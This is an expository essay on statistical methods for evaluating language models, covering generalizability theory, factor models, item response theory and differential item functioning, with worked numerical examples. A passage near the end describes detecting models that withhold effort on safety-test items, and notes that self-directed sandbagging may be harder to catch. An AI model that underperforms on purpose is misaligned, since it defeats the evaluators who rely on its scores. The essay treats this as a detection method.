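*Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) argues that much of the variation in model rankings comes from implementation choices that published scores don't reveal. The paper calls this the "benchmark iceberg". Using statistical models of individual test items, it shows that minor changes to these choices can alter the rankings.

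The size of the hidden part depends on which choices an evaluator varies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to MMLU with four versions of the prompt. Differences among questions accounted for about 80 percent of the uncertainty in average accuracy, and the prompt for only 2.7 percent. These figures exclude a fifth version, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were therefore cut off before they gave one, and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70 percent. An evaluator who saw only that figure might attribute it to fragile knowledge in the models rather than to the missing instruction.

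Messing scored AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three AI judges. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered, but the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73 percent of the uncertainty. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter before running a large test.

Messing also examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, using results from 17 models and six harnesses. The effect of a harness varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If this variation is independent for each model, two equally good models would typically differ by about 5 points on any one harness (3.5 × √2). The leaderboard's published error bars, which reflected only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included the variation among tasks and harnesses, the error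 bars separated none.

Repeated runs also measure uncertainty poorly in other tests. In its comparison of models, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6 percent of the variance to repetition. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for benchmarks, questions, models and the number of tokens used.

### Six benchmarks and 4,000 models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They grouped the models by architecture, by contributor (mainly the account that submitted the model) and by deployment, which includes how developers tuned it. Their estimates add up as follows:

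| Source of variance | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43.1 |
| Architecture, contributor, deployment and their combinations | 27.2 |
| Interactions of these features with the benchmark | 14.8 |
| Residual | 15.0 |

Differences in difficulty are a main effect, so they don't change rankings. From the other three shares, we estimate that a ranking on one benchmark has a reliability of 0.48. Averaging six benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.85 if the residual averages out, but only to 0.61 if it doesn't.

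We can't tell from these figures how much of the variance comes from format, because the benchmarks also differ in subject. A model that developers tuned for mathematics should gain more on the mathematics benchmark, and the analysis would count that gain as an interaction. To isolate the effect of format, Hardy and colleagues would have needed the same questions in several formats.

The contributor accounted for 8.6 percent of the variance and the architecture for 4.2 percent. Contributors use different training data and tuning methods, so their share may reflect real differences in capability. It is unwanted variance only for someone comparing architectures.

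### Can a factor model find the capabilities?

A factor model explains the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved variables, called factors, and gives each test its own error term. Researchers hope the factors correspond to capabilities and the error terms capture the quirks of each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews a study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac tried to fit factors based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends. They could not get an acceptable fit. In the model they settled on, one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

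Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Size therefore explains only part of the agreement between tasks.

An ordinary factor model of these scores had one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's new model adds size as an influence on the factors. It also transforms each score to allow for guessing and for the way scores flatten out near chance and near 100 percent:

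transformed score = log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

In the new model, the largest factor explained only 41 percent, and the next two explained 36 and 14 percent. The transformation of the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, since a version with the transformed scores but without size gave almost the same split, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes instead that the new model removed a factor that had stood in for size, but the model's three largest factors still correlate with size.

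Kearns also tested whether separating out measurement error helps predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The test compared the new model with principal component analysis, which has no error terms and treats all variation as shared across tasks. The new model had a lower average error (1.16 versus 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

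Error terms can account for the quirks of a single test, but not for the effects of a format that all the tests share. The leaderboard presented all 19 tasks as multiple choice and treated the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. If some models are better at handling lettered options, that skill raises their scores on every task and becomes part of a factor. Detecting this with Campbell and Fiske's table would require results from at least one more format.

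Hardy and colleagues found that their flexible factor models still fitted well after they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the factors match the capabilities the benchmarks are named after.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by an estimated general factor instead of the average score. Of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent, only one stayed there, although about 90 percent stayed in the top 10 percent. They attribute the changes to noise, but the general factor is also a different quantity from the average score. For example, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the score specific to the instruction-following benchmark, but not on the general factor. Models that follow instructions well would therefore fall in the new ranking even if every score were perfectly accurate.

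### Performance on these questions or on others like them

A statistical model also requires evaluators to decide what they want to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well the model would do on all the questions the benchmark could have included.

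Suppose two systems score 80 percent on 200 questions. System M has an 80 percent chance of answering any question correctly, while System N always answers the same 160 correctly and fails the other 40. After one run, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is 2.8 points for M and zero for N. The standard error of generalized accuracy is about 2.8 points for both. Ten runs would reduce this second error to 0.9 points for M but leave it unchanged for N, because testing N on new questions is the only way to find out whether these 200 were unusually easy for it.

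Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, describes a group of models that averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when repeating the same table question than when repeating the same argument question, but their success varied more across the table questions.

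An evaluator could use this to decide whether to add more runs or more questions. But neither target covers a change of format. If every question in the benchmark is multiple choice, generalized accuracy describes performance on other multiple-choice questions, and its error bars don't include how the score would change with free-response questions.

### Models are relatives, not a random sample

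These methods come from research on people, where psychologists can try to draw a random sample from a population. Language models are much harder to sample. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of the same few base models, or mergers of several. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes quickly.

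Related models make results look more precise than they are. Suppose 4,000 entries consist of 100 families of 40, and the scores of two members of a family have a correlation of 0.8. The average of all the entries is then only about as precise as an average of 124 unrelated models:

4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.8) = 124

Models that share a base model can also create a false pattern in Campbell and Fiske's table. If a developer trained one base model heavily on multiple-choice questions, its 40 descendants may all do well on multiple-choice tests. The correlations between those tests will rise as if 40 independent models had shown the same effect.

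Researchers can reduce the problem but not remove it. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates. Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families to calculate their error bars. They also found similar results for models released before and after October 2024. But different families may still share training data and methods.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the sample. The variance of 60 in the earlier example might come from mixing tiny and very large models. Among the ten best, the variance between models might be only 6. If the other variances stayed the same, reliability would fall to 6/46, or 0.13, with one format and 6/16, or 0.38, with four. A test that ranks thousands of models well may therefore be little help in choosing between the top two.

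An evaluator doesn't need a population of models to make that choice. Messing treats models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately, and generalises only over things like questions and prompts. Suppose System K beats System L by 6, −2, 9 and 3 points in four formats. The average lead is 4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3.5 to 11.5 if the four formats are a fair sample of the reasonable ones. K may well be better, but the evaluator would need more formats to be confident.

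## Items that behave differently for equally able groups

A variance estimate can show that format matters across a whole test, but not which puzzles are responsible. Evaluators can look for them by analysing *differential item functioning* (DIF), as test developers do to find unfair questions. An item shows DIF if groups with the same measured ability have different success rates on it. AI researchers have begun to apply the method to benchmarks.

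### Item response theory

The simplest measure of ability is the number of right answers. *Item response theory* (IRT) instead estimates the test-taker's ability together with the properties of each item. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance of a right answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50 percent. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. For two items with a difficulty of 0, the formula gives:

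| Ability | Chance of success, a = 1.5 (%) | Chance of success, a = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18 | 38 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 82 | 62 |

The first item separates weak models from strong ones much better than the second. Software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

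The one-parameter, or Rasch, model gives every item the same discrimination. A third parameter sets a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, and a fourth sets a maximum for items that even the strongest models sometimes get wrong.

In the two-parameter IRT model, a right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so success on the first item above counts three times as much as success on the second. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out.

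### Weaker models or a different kind of item?

Suppose 100 models read grids as text and 100 other models read them as images. All 200 also take a set of rule-finding problems posed in words, where the form of the grids can't affect them. An evaluator divides the models by their scores on the worded problems and looks at their results on one grid puzzle:

| Score on worded problems | Text models | Image models |
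|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 models, 40% solve the puzzle | 80 models, 40% solve the puzzle |
| High | 80 models, 80% solve the puzzle | 20 models, 80% solve the puzzle |
| All | 72% solve the puzzle | 48% solve the puzzle |

The text models score 24 points higher on the puzzle, but it shows no differential item functioning (DIF), because models from either group with similar scores on the worded problems do equally well on it. The whole gap comes from the text group having more strong models.

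Now suppose the two groups are equally strong, with 50 models in each half, and get these results on another puzzle:

| Score on worded problems | Text models, right | Text models, wrong | Image models, right | Image models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

This time the text models do better at both levels, by 60 to 30 percent among low scorers and 90 to 70 percent among high scorers. The *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio*, which comes from a 1959 method for studying disease, combines the levels into one number. With n as the number of models at each level:

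α = Σ(text right × image wrong / n) / Σ(text wrong × image right / n)

α = (30 × 35/100 + 45 × 15/100) / (20 × 15/100 + 5 × 35/100) = 17.25 / 4.75 = 3.63

At equal measured ability, the odds of solving the puzzle are about 3.6 times as high for a text model. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, puts this ratio on a scale where 0 means no DIF:

D = −2.35 ln α = −3.03

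A negative value means that the item favours the reference group, here the text models. ETS sorts items into three classes, which Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, define as follows:

| Class | Size of D, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | Too large for A but not large enough for C |
| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

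The standard error of D in this example is about 0.79, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.6 to −1.5. The whole interval is below −1, so the puzzle belongs in class C.

### When the gap depends on ability

The puzzle has an odds ratio of 3.5 among low scorers and 3.9 among high scorers. When the disadvantage is about the same at every ability level, as it is here, the DIF is *uniform*. In IRT terms, the item is harder for one group but discriminates equally well in both. With *non-uniform* DIF, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

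The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss an advantage that reverses between low and high scorers. If the high scorers swapped results, with 35 text models and 45 image models solving the puzzle, α would fall to 1.26 and D would rise to −0.54. The puzzle would look harmless, even though weak models do much better with text and strong models do much better with images.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the log odds of a right answer from the matching score M and the group G, which is 0 for text models and 1 for image models:

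log odds = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃(M × G)

The evaluator fits the formula with M alone, then adds G, then adds the product of M and G. If adding G significantly improves the fit, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the product does, that is evidence of non-uniform DIF. When M is 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers, the original puzzle has a β₂ of −1.25 and a β₃ of only −0.10. Swapping the high scorers' results changes β₃ to 2.60.

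### One model tested in two formats

DIF methods compare different test-takers, so they have to match them on ability. When the same model takes a puzzle in both formats, the match is already perfect, and the evaluator should compare the two results puzzle by puzzle. Suppose one system tries 100 puzzles both ways:

| | Right from the image | Wrong from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right from text | 45 | 30 |
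| Wrong from text | 5 | 20 |

The system solves 75 of 100 puzzles when they are presented as text and 50 when the same puzzles are presented as images. The result is the same in both formats for 65 puzzles, so only the other 35 help show which format is better. The system solved 30 of those only from text and 5 only from images. If format made no difference, we would expect about half of the 35 to be solved only from text. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives (30 − 5)²/(30 + 5) = 17.9, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level.

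The same totals could come from a much less consistent pattern. If the system had solved 50 puzzles only from text and 25 only from the image, it would still score 75 on text and 50 on images, but the statistic would fall to 8.3. A Mantel-Haenszel analysis would lose this information because it would treat the two sets of answers as coming from different models.

### What the matching score must leave out

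The worked example matches models on the worded problems because the form of the grids doesn't affect them. Suppose the evaluator instead matched models on their total score across 40 equally hard items, and reading images lowered a model's average score on 20 of them by 25 points. An image model's total would then be 12.5 points below that of a text model of the same ability. It would be matched with a weaker text model, so the 20 affected items would seem only 12.5 points harder for image models, and the other 20 would seem 12.5 points easier.

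If images lowered scores by 25 points on every item, no item would show DIF, and the image models would look less able. A test made up entirely of images can therefore be unfair to models that read images badly even if no item is flagged.

Researchers can leave the item under test out of the matching score, which helps if few other items are affected. They can also remove flagged items, recalculate the score and test again, or match on *anchor items*, which they have reason to believe work the same way for both groups. These remedies fail if most of the remaining items share the problem, so the best anchors are items designed to avoid the suspected barrier.

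### Translated items

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether translation makes particular questions harder. They used MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of MMLU in seven languages. About 100 models answered each set. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. They compared each remaining item's difficulty in the other languages with its difficulty in English, after adjusting for some languages being harder overall.

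On average, 48.3 percent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 percent of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu on MGSM at 63 percent. If we count the anchors as unaffected, the averages fall to about 36 and 24 percent of all items. For a model with an even chance of answering a flagged item correctly, the average shift changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

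The same models took every version, so the data are paired, but Dhar and colleagues fitted each language separately, which probably makes the test less sensitive. But shared ancestry among the models makes the results look more precise than they are. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may understand Swahili much better.

A flagged item could contain a translation error, which a translator can fix, or its Swahili wording could be correct but unfamiliar to the models. Unfamiliar wording is a reading problem, which counts as an artifact only if the claim is about arithmetic itself.

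### Model families and close rankings

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for items that favour particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen. After adjusting for many dimensions of ability, they kept the half of each benchmark that depended least on family. They balanced this half by topic and difficulty, then used it to score models from uploaders whose results they had not used to select the items. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and balance.

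They focused on pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the last two benchmarks below, test common sense.

| Benchmark | Pairs that swapped places on low-DIF items (%) | Pairs that swapped places on random items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
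| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

In four of the five benchmarks, between 30.9 and 47.1 percent of these near-ties reversed, many more than random selection would explain. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all pairs of models from different families swapped places, so the overall rankings hardly changed. A half-point lead is therefore poor evidence that one model is better, but this problem usually doesn't reverse a ten-point lead.

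Family differences don't account for the whole effect. Close pairs within a family also reversed about 10 points more often than they did with random items, so the selection must have changed something else about the test. No family gained on all the benchmarks. Two AI annotators compared 250 high-DIF items with similar low-DIF items and found no reliable difference in broad content. The patterns recurred in a separate half of the data, so they aren't just noise, but their cause is unknown.

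Models can also differ in ways that family labels don't capture. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, that differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard. One does better at ordering adjectives and the other at simple logical deduction. The method places models and items on a map, where a shorter distance between a model and an item means the model is more likely to succeed than its overall performance and the item's difficulty would predict. It also estimates whether a model does better when a particular answer is correct, which can reveal a preference for one option.

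### People against chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, on a 22-question chemistry test and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. For each question, the researchers matched test-takers on their scores on all the other questions. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test.

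Two of the chemistry questions that were harder for chatbots required interpreting diagrams of particles in solution. Students answered them correctly 92 and 97 percent of the time, while chatbots did so 48 and 67 percent of the time. Chatbots did better than matched students on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt is made of neutral atoms.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged three on the chemistry test that had almost no correlation with the rest of that test. The researchers recommend excluding such questions.

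Random groups of students don't reproduce the similarity between runs of the same model, so this check may make the results look more certain than they are. The chatbot group consisted of 20 runs of each of six models, and 20 runs of GPT-4o are much more alike than 20 students. With only six models, one that is especially bad at diagrams could create much of the difference.

The comparison of methods also seems to contain a mistake. The Mantel-Haenszel table includes all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but gives the opposite direction for every one. For instance, it lists the two diagram questions as favouring chatbots. Random error would not reverse all 20, so someone probably swapped the labels. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason to distrust Mantel-Haenszel, but its higher rate of false alarms in the student-only runs is a better reason.

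Two chemistry experts suggested explanations for the flagged questions, but they knew which group each question favoured and didn't examine unflagged questions for comparison. The diagram explanation is plausible and easy to test. An evaluator could give the same chatbots an accurate description of each diagram and see whether they catch up.

### Real abilities that look like bias

DIF analysis usually assumes that the matching score measures a single ability. Suppose a safety test has 40 direct requests for harmful help and 10 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Models from two developers refuse them at these rates:

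| | Direct requests refused | Copyright requests refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 90% | 50% | 41 of 50 |
| Developer Y | 80% | 90% | 41 of 50 |

The totals match, so the analysis treats X's and Y's models as equally good at refusing. Each copyright item then appears to favour Y by 40 points, even though nothing is wrong with those items and X's models really are worse at refusing such requests.

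Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found something similar in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 items. When they instead matched the models separately on direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests, only one flag remained. The number of items flagged by the logistic check fell from 17 to 2. A statistical model with these three abilities also predicted held-out responses better than one with a single ability. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend on what a model has memorised as well as on its willingness to refuse.

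Narrower matching can also hide real problems. If one developer's models have trouble with every copyright item because of how the requests are worded, matching models on their copyright scores removes the evidence of that problem. The groups were very small too, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models spread over three levels of ability. The results are good evidence that the total score mixes several things, but they only weakly support the conclusion that developers don't differ on particular items.

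Maeda and Lu reached a related conclusion about school tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items, then looked for the words that influenced the predictions. Many were ordinary subject terms, such as "summarize", which predicted an advantage for girls. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and the test is supposed to measure writing. Boys would then have a small advantage on the many other items, but only the few writing items would have gaps large enough to flag.

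The words are only correlated with DIF, and the best of these models explained about a third of its variation. Still, the explanation is consistent with the refusal example, where a 40-point gap on ten items offsets a 10-point gap on forty. Removing the flagged items would reduce what both tests cover and would not make them fairer.

*Multidimensional* IRT addresses the problem by giving each model several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies it to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about the benchmarks' purposes, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that people usually group with safety benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model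 lost track of who was who in the question, in which case reasoning is the source of irrelevant variance.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question in 79 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent using the model's average score on the benchmark, but the average was slightly better for ranking models. The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis. BenchMIRT groups HarmBench's direct and contextual requests under safety, while Stewart and colleagues predicted responses better by separating them. Both analyses set the copyright items apart, which makes that distinction more credible. All of BenchMIRT's models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer models may show a different pattern.

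### Too few models

Maeda and Lu say that analysing differential item functioning (DIF) usually requires responses from hundreds or even thousands of people in each group for every item. Testing organisations can collect answers from thousands of students, but many benchmarks have results from only a few dozen models.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show that if every strong model happens to pass an item and every weak one fails it, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The item then looks extremely informative, perhaps only by luck. They randomly split their 192 models into two halves and chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that made extreme values less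 likely raised this to 68 percent.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI models often form clusters, with old small models in one and new large models in another. Poor ability estimates are a serious concern for differential item functioning (DIF) analysis because they lead to bad matches between models from different groups.

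*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that IRT difficulties and abilities depend on the population of models tested. Even estimates from a large sample can therefore become outdated as models change. For example, an item that distinguished between models in 2024 may not distinguish between those tested in 2026.

### Wrong keys and unusual test-takers

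IRT is more convincing as a way to find wrong answer keys. On a sound item, stronger models should be right more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, stronger models will be more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it.

Land and Bikel used this to search 20,986 items from seven benchmarks for mislabelled ones. They fitted a four-parameter IRT model to each item twice. In one fit, the chance of matching the key approached 100 percent as ability rose, and in the other it approached zero. They ranked the items by how much better the second fit was. Excluding items whose best answer was a matter of opinion, 95 percent of the top 200 were mislabelled. One answer key marked as correct the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

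The 95 percent figure relies on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. If strong models share a misconception, they will disagree with a correct key, and the judges may also call it wrong. People should check the flagged items before changing scores. A small team could start with a much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, which was right on 91.5 percent of its top 200 items.

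Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others had passed from older datasets into new benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge the quality of answers, agreed with the apparently wrong answer keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In either case, its score on that benchmark is weak evidence of good judgment.

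Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used IRT to look for withheld effort. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. They instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some HarmBench items, and their test detected at least 80 percent of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If a model holds back equally on every item, its answers look like those of a model with a different ability, so the evaluator needs an earlier result for comparison. A model that decides by itself when to hold back might be harder to detect than one following a prompt.

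### Investigating a flagged item

The D of −3.03 in the grid example is large, but it has several possible explanations. The harness may have shrunk the image so far that two colours looked alike. The image models may be worse at finding the puzzle's spatial rule, a skill the worded problems didn't measure. The two groups may also differ in how their developers trained them, since nobody assigned models to text or images at random.

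An item can also be flagged by chance. An evaluator who tests 400 puzzles at the 5 percent level should expect about 20 significant results even if every puzzle behaves the same for equally able groups. Requiring a large effect removes many of these false positives, and using a stricter threshold or retesting on a second set of models can remove more.

The evaluator can then test these explanations by changing the puzzle. Redrawing it at a larger size would test the first. If the image models can also read text, giving them the grid as text would show whether they can find the rule, and a paired analysis could measure the gain. Other puzzles with the same spatial rule but simpler pictures would help test the second. Even if image reading is the cause, it is an artifact only when the score is meant to measure something else.

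Researchers can't analyze differential item functioning (DIF) if developers publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should also publish each item, the exact input the model received, its response and the score. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original item separately from the version given to the model, so researchers can check whether a harness changed the question. But each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, and many still have too few for a reliable DIF analysis.

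Publishing items also makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping some items private and giving outside auditors access to the responses can reduce this risk. Ai2 raises another risk, that someone could use item statistics to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model can pass. Such removals are easier to detect when the full set of items is public, because anyone can compare the shortened test with the original.
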